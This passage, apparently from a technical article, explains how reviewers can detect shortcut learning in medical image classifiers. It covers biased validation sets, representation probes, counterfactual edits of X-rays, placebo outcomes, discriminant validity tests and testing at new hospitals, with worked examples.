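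The validation sets had the same bias as the training sets, so a model could achieve high average accuracy by using the shortcut. On one version of the cancer data, the uncorrected network correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images but only 55.3% of a balanced test set, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. Delzer and Bender therefore selected most of the corrected models by their average accuracy across groups. This measure is unreliable when a group has only two images, because the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky answer can determine which model is selected. For P-ClArC on one version of the hair data, validation accuracy was highest when the correction followed the network's first layer, while test accuracy was highest when it followed the sixth.

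Trying many settings makes this worse. A model that correctly classifies half the images in the two rare groups will get all four of their validation images right one time in 16. If a developer tries 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 72%. *Phantom Evidence* therefore recommends running the whole analysis, including the selection, on a negative control, in which the claimed effect cannot exist. Here the developer could repeat the entire search with shuffled labels and check how well the winning model scores.

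Many developers would not have correct group records either. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image the network used, but obtained usable records for only five of the nine versions. In the cancer data, the clustering sometimes grouped images by a black bar found on a few of them instead of by the hospital's colours. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was a possible shortcut that nobody had planned to test.

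### Predicting the confounder from the representation

A reviewer with access to the model's internal representation can try to predict the hospital from it with a simple classifier, or probe, as Schrouff and colleagues did for the coloured strip. The probe's test data must be balanced, because in the original two-hospital data a representation containing only the correct diagnosis would still predict the hospital 80% of the time.

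A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) tests whether it does by varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute, such as age, and measuring how fairness changes. If the differences between groups grow as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. According to the review in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), this method showed that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always lead to unfair predictions.

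The probe is useless for judging a correction that retrains only the last layer. The representation stays the same, so the probe does equally well before and after, even if the new last layer ignores the hospital completely. A probe at chance level is more encouraging, but a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one would find. Neither result is enough to accept or reject the model.

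### Editing the confounder

Paired edits test more directly whether the model uses the confounder. The reviewer edits the confounder in each test image, as in the skin-lesion experiments, and measures the change rate, which is the share of predictions that differ after the edit.

Xing and colleagues did this with the view of chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect effusions at each of ten bias levels from 0.50 to 0.95, then used a generator to produce a version of every test image in the other view. The change rate was 11% at the lowest bias level and 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images declined as the bias increased, staying between 0.72 and 0.84, but a lower AUC does not show that the view is the cause.

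As a control, the researchers flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their colours. The change rate for these random edits stayed flat across the bias levels, so the networks had not simply become more sensitive to any alteration. But the random edits did not pass through the generator, so this control cannot rule out that the networks reacted to traces the generator left in the images. Passing images through the generator without changing the view would be a better control. Such traces could explain part of the 11%, but they are less likely to explain the rise across bias levels, because the same generator edited the images at every level.

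The edits also need checking. A separate classifier confirmed that the generator had changed the view in 99.5% of a sample of test images. Without this check, a low change rate might only mean that the edits had failed, as they often did with Alavi's generated backgrounds. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, count an edit only if it changes the classifier's decision and demonstrably changes the intended feature. With this method, they found that a classifier for freight and passenger cars on railways partly relied on the tracks.

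An edit can also change more than intended. In a test of the X-ray generator, the apparent effusion status stayed the same in only 72.6% of view edits. Some of these changes may be errors by the classifier that judged the images, which needs auditing like any other validator. When Xing and colleagues edited the effusion itself, six classifiers judged the edit successful in 32.0% to 47.2% of the same images. Even a model that ignores the view could therefore have a change rate above zero, so a reviewer should compare its rate with that of a reference model trained on balanced data.

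A low change rate is convincing only if the test would have detected a real dependence. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) checks this with positive controls, which are networks trained to recognise the edited feature itself, such as pigmentation. Their predictions should change when that feature is edited. A network trained on shuffled melanoma labels is a negative control. The researchers warn that the positive controls may be too easy to pass, because the model that labelled the features for them also supplied the generator's inputs, so the labels and inputs could share the same bias.

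A reviewer without a generator can cover parts of the image instead. If a model still detects a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but its performance figures showed no such evidence for glaucoma. A model can also use the wrong feature within the right region.

### Comparing remedies with a separate generator

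Xing and colleagues used the same test to compare three ways of doubling the number of images in the biased training data. The table shows the change rate under view edits at three bias levels, and the AUC on real images at the highest level.

| Training data | Change rate at 0.50 | Change rate at 0.75 | Change rate at 0.95 | AUC at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
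| With rare groups upsampled | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| With random crops, rotations and colour changes | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| With view-edited images | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Only the view-edited images kept the change rate low at every level. A reviewer going by AUC would have chosen upsampling, which left a change rate of 46.8%. The rates without any remedy differ from the 11% and 47% in the earlier experiment, and at the highest level they varied widely between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than any single rate.

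The researchers used one generator to make the training images and another to make the test images. Had they used the same one for both, a network could have passed by learning to ignore that generator's particular edits while still responding to real differences between the views. The test is only partly independent, though, because both generators are versions of the same model adapted to the same collection of X-rays and may make similar mistakes. Real images from patients who had both views taken on the same day would provide a stronger test.

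The experiment also shows why a small difference in AUC between groups is weak evidence that a remedy worked. Without a remedy, the AUCs for AP and PA images differed by 0.081 at the lowest bias level and 0.084 at the highest, although the change rate rose from 7.0% to 59.3%. The AUC for one view depends only on how the model ranks the images in that view. If the model adds the same amount to the score of every PA image, the ranking within each view stays the same, but more PA patients end up above the threshold for a diagnosis. The reviewer should therefore ask for the accuracy in each group at the threshold doctors will use.

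### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is something the confounder predicts but the core feature does not. If the model's answers predict that outcome among patients with the same diagnosis, the model is using more than the core feature.

Suppose 80% of the patients at hospital A and 20% of those at B have the same insurer, and insurance is unrelated to their health. Among the 1,000 sick patients, the shadow rule diagnoses 75% as sick, whether or not they have this insurer. The hospital rule diagnoses 94% of those with the insurer as sick (640 of 680) and 50% of the others (160 of 320). A reviewer could find this difference without hospital records, but it would not identify the hospital as the cause. A placebo unrelated to the hospital would not reveal the problem.

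*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) uses placebo outcomes to check experiments on people simulated by a language model. Its two requirements for a good placebo outcome are that the hidden confounder affects it and the treatment does not. The researchers ask the simulated people about stable traits, such as their demographics. If the answers differ between the treatment and control groups, changing the treatment in the prompt has also changed who is being simulated.

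Researchers can also use a placebo to test whether a correction for known confounders was thorough enough. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) uses exposures that cannot affect the outcome. If researchers have measured every confounder and such an exposure is still associated with the outcome after the correction, the correction was inadequate.

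*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns a related idea into a statistical test. A model passes if it predicts the intended outcome significantly better than a forbidden one, such as race or gender, after being calibrated separately for each. In the two-hospital data, the shadow rule predicts the diagnosis correctly 75% of the time and the hospital 65%, so it should pass in a large enough sample. The hospital rule fails because it predicts the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time but the hospital 100%. Coston's admissions model passed for gender but not for race.

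Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, because the test may have missed a real difference. A pass requires only that the model predict the diagnosis better than the hospital, so a model that relies partly on the hospital can still pass.

### New sites and later periods

Testing on data from a new hospital can reveal confounders that nobody has listed. Besides scanners and disease rates, hospitals can differ in their imaging protocols (*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, 2024) and in their workflows and patient demographics (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, 2026). Because all of these can change at once, the test is demanding, but a failure is hard to explain.

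Testing at a new hospital can show whether the remedy worked only if the confounder's relation to the label is different there. If the new hospital also uses portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, a model that relies on the scanner will do well there too. Before running the test, the reviewer should make a balance table for the new hospital.

Data from a later period at the same hospital usually differ from the training data in fewer ways than data from another hospital do. If the hospital has replaced its scanners but still treats similar patients, a drop in accuracy suggests that the scanners are the cause. The later data count as new only if the developer has not used any of them to choose settings. If no new data are available, sensitivity analysis can bound the possible error only by assuming how much deployment conditions will differ from the existing data.

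### A failure at a third hospital

Suppose a model is right for 85% of the patients in each of the four groups at hospitals A and B, so it passes the balanced test. At hospital C, where half the patients are sick, it is right for 98% of the sick but only 55% of the healthy, so its overall accuracy there is about 77%.

A different proportion of sick patients cannot by itself explain this, because the model was equally accurate for sick and healthy patients at A and B. Several other explanations remain possible.

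| Explanation | Next check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses another shortcut, such as the portable scanner | Split the results from A and B by scanner | Accuracy depends strongly on the scanner |
| C processes its images differently | Process the original files from A and B with C's software | Accuracy falls for the same patients |
| Healthy patients at C more often have harmless changes that resemble the disease | Compare patients with similar changes at all three hospitals | The difference in accuracy disappears |
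| Doctors at C require clearer signs before diagnosing the disease | Have the same radiologists re-read images from all three hospitals without knowing the source | They diagnose many of C's "healthy" patients as sick |

Splitting the existing results comes first because it needs no new data. At A and B, staff use the portable scanner for 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones, as in the earlier example. The split might give these accuracies at both hospitals:

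| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 98% | 55% |
| Healthy | 55% | 98% |

These figures average to 85% for the sick and 85% for the healthy, so the test balanced for hospital did not reveal the problem. If C uses only portable scanners, the figures also match C's results exactly. Editing the scanner's traces in images from A and B would then test whether the scanner itself changes the predictions. If accuracy had been 85% in all four cells, the reviewer would move on to the image processing.

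The AUC at C could be misleading. Every patient there has the same type of scanner, so the shortcut may raise all the scores by a similar amount and leave the ranking intact. A developer who saw a normal AUC might simply raise the threshold for C. Accuracy there would improve, but the model would still misdiagnose patients at any hospital that uses both scanners.
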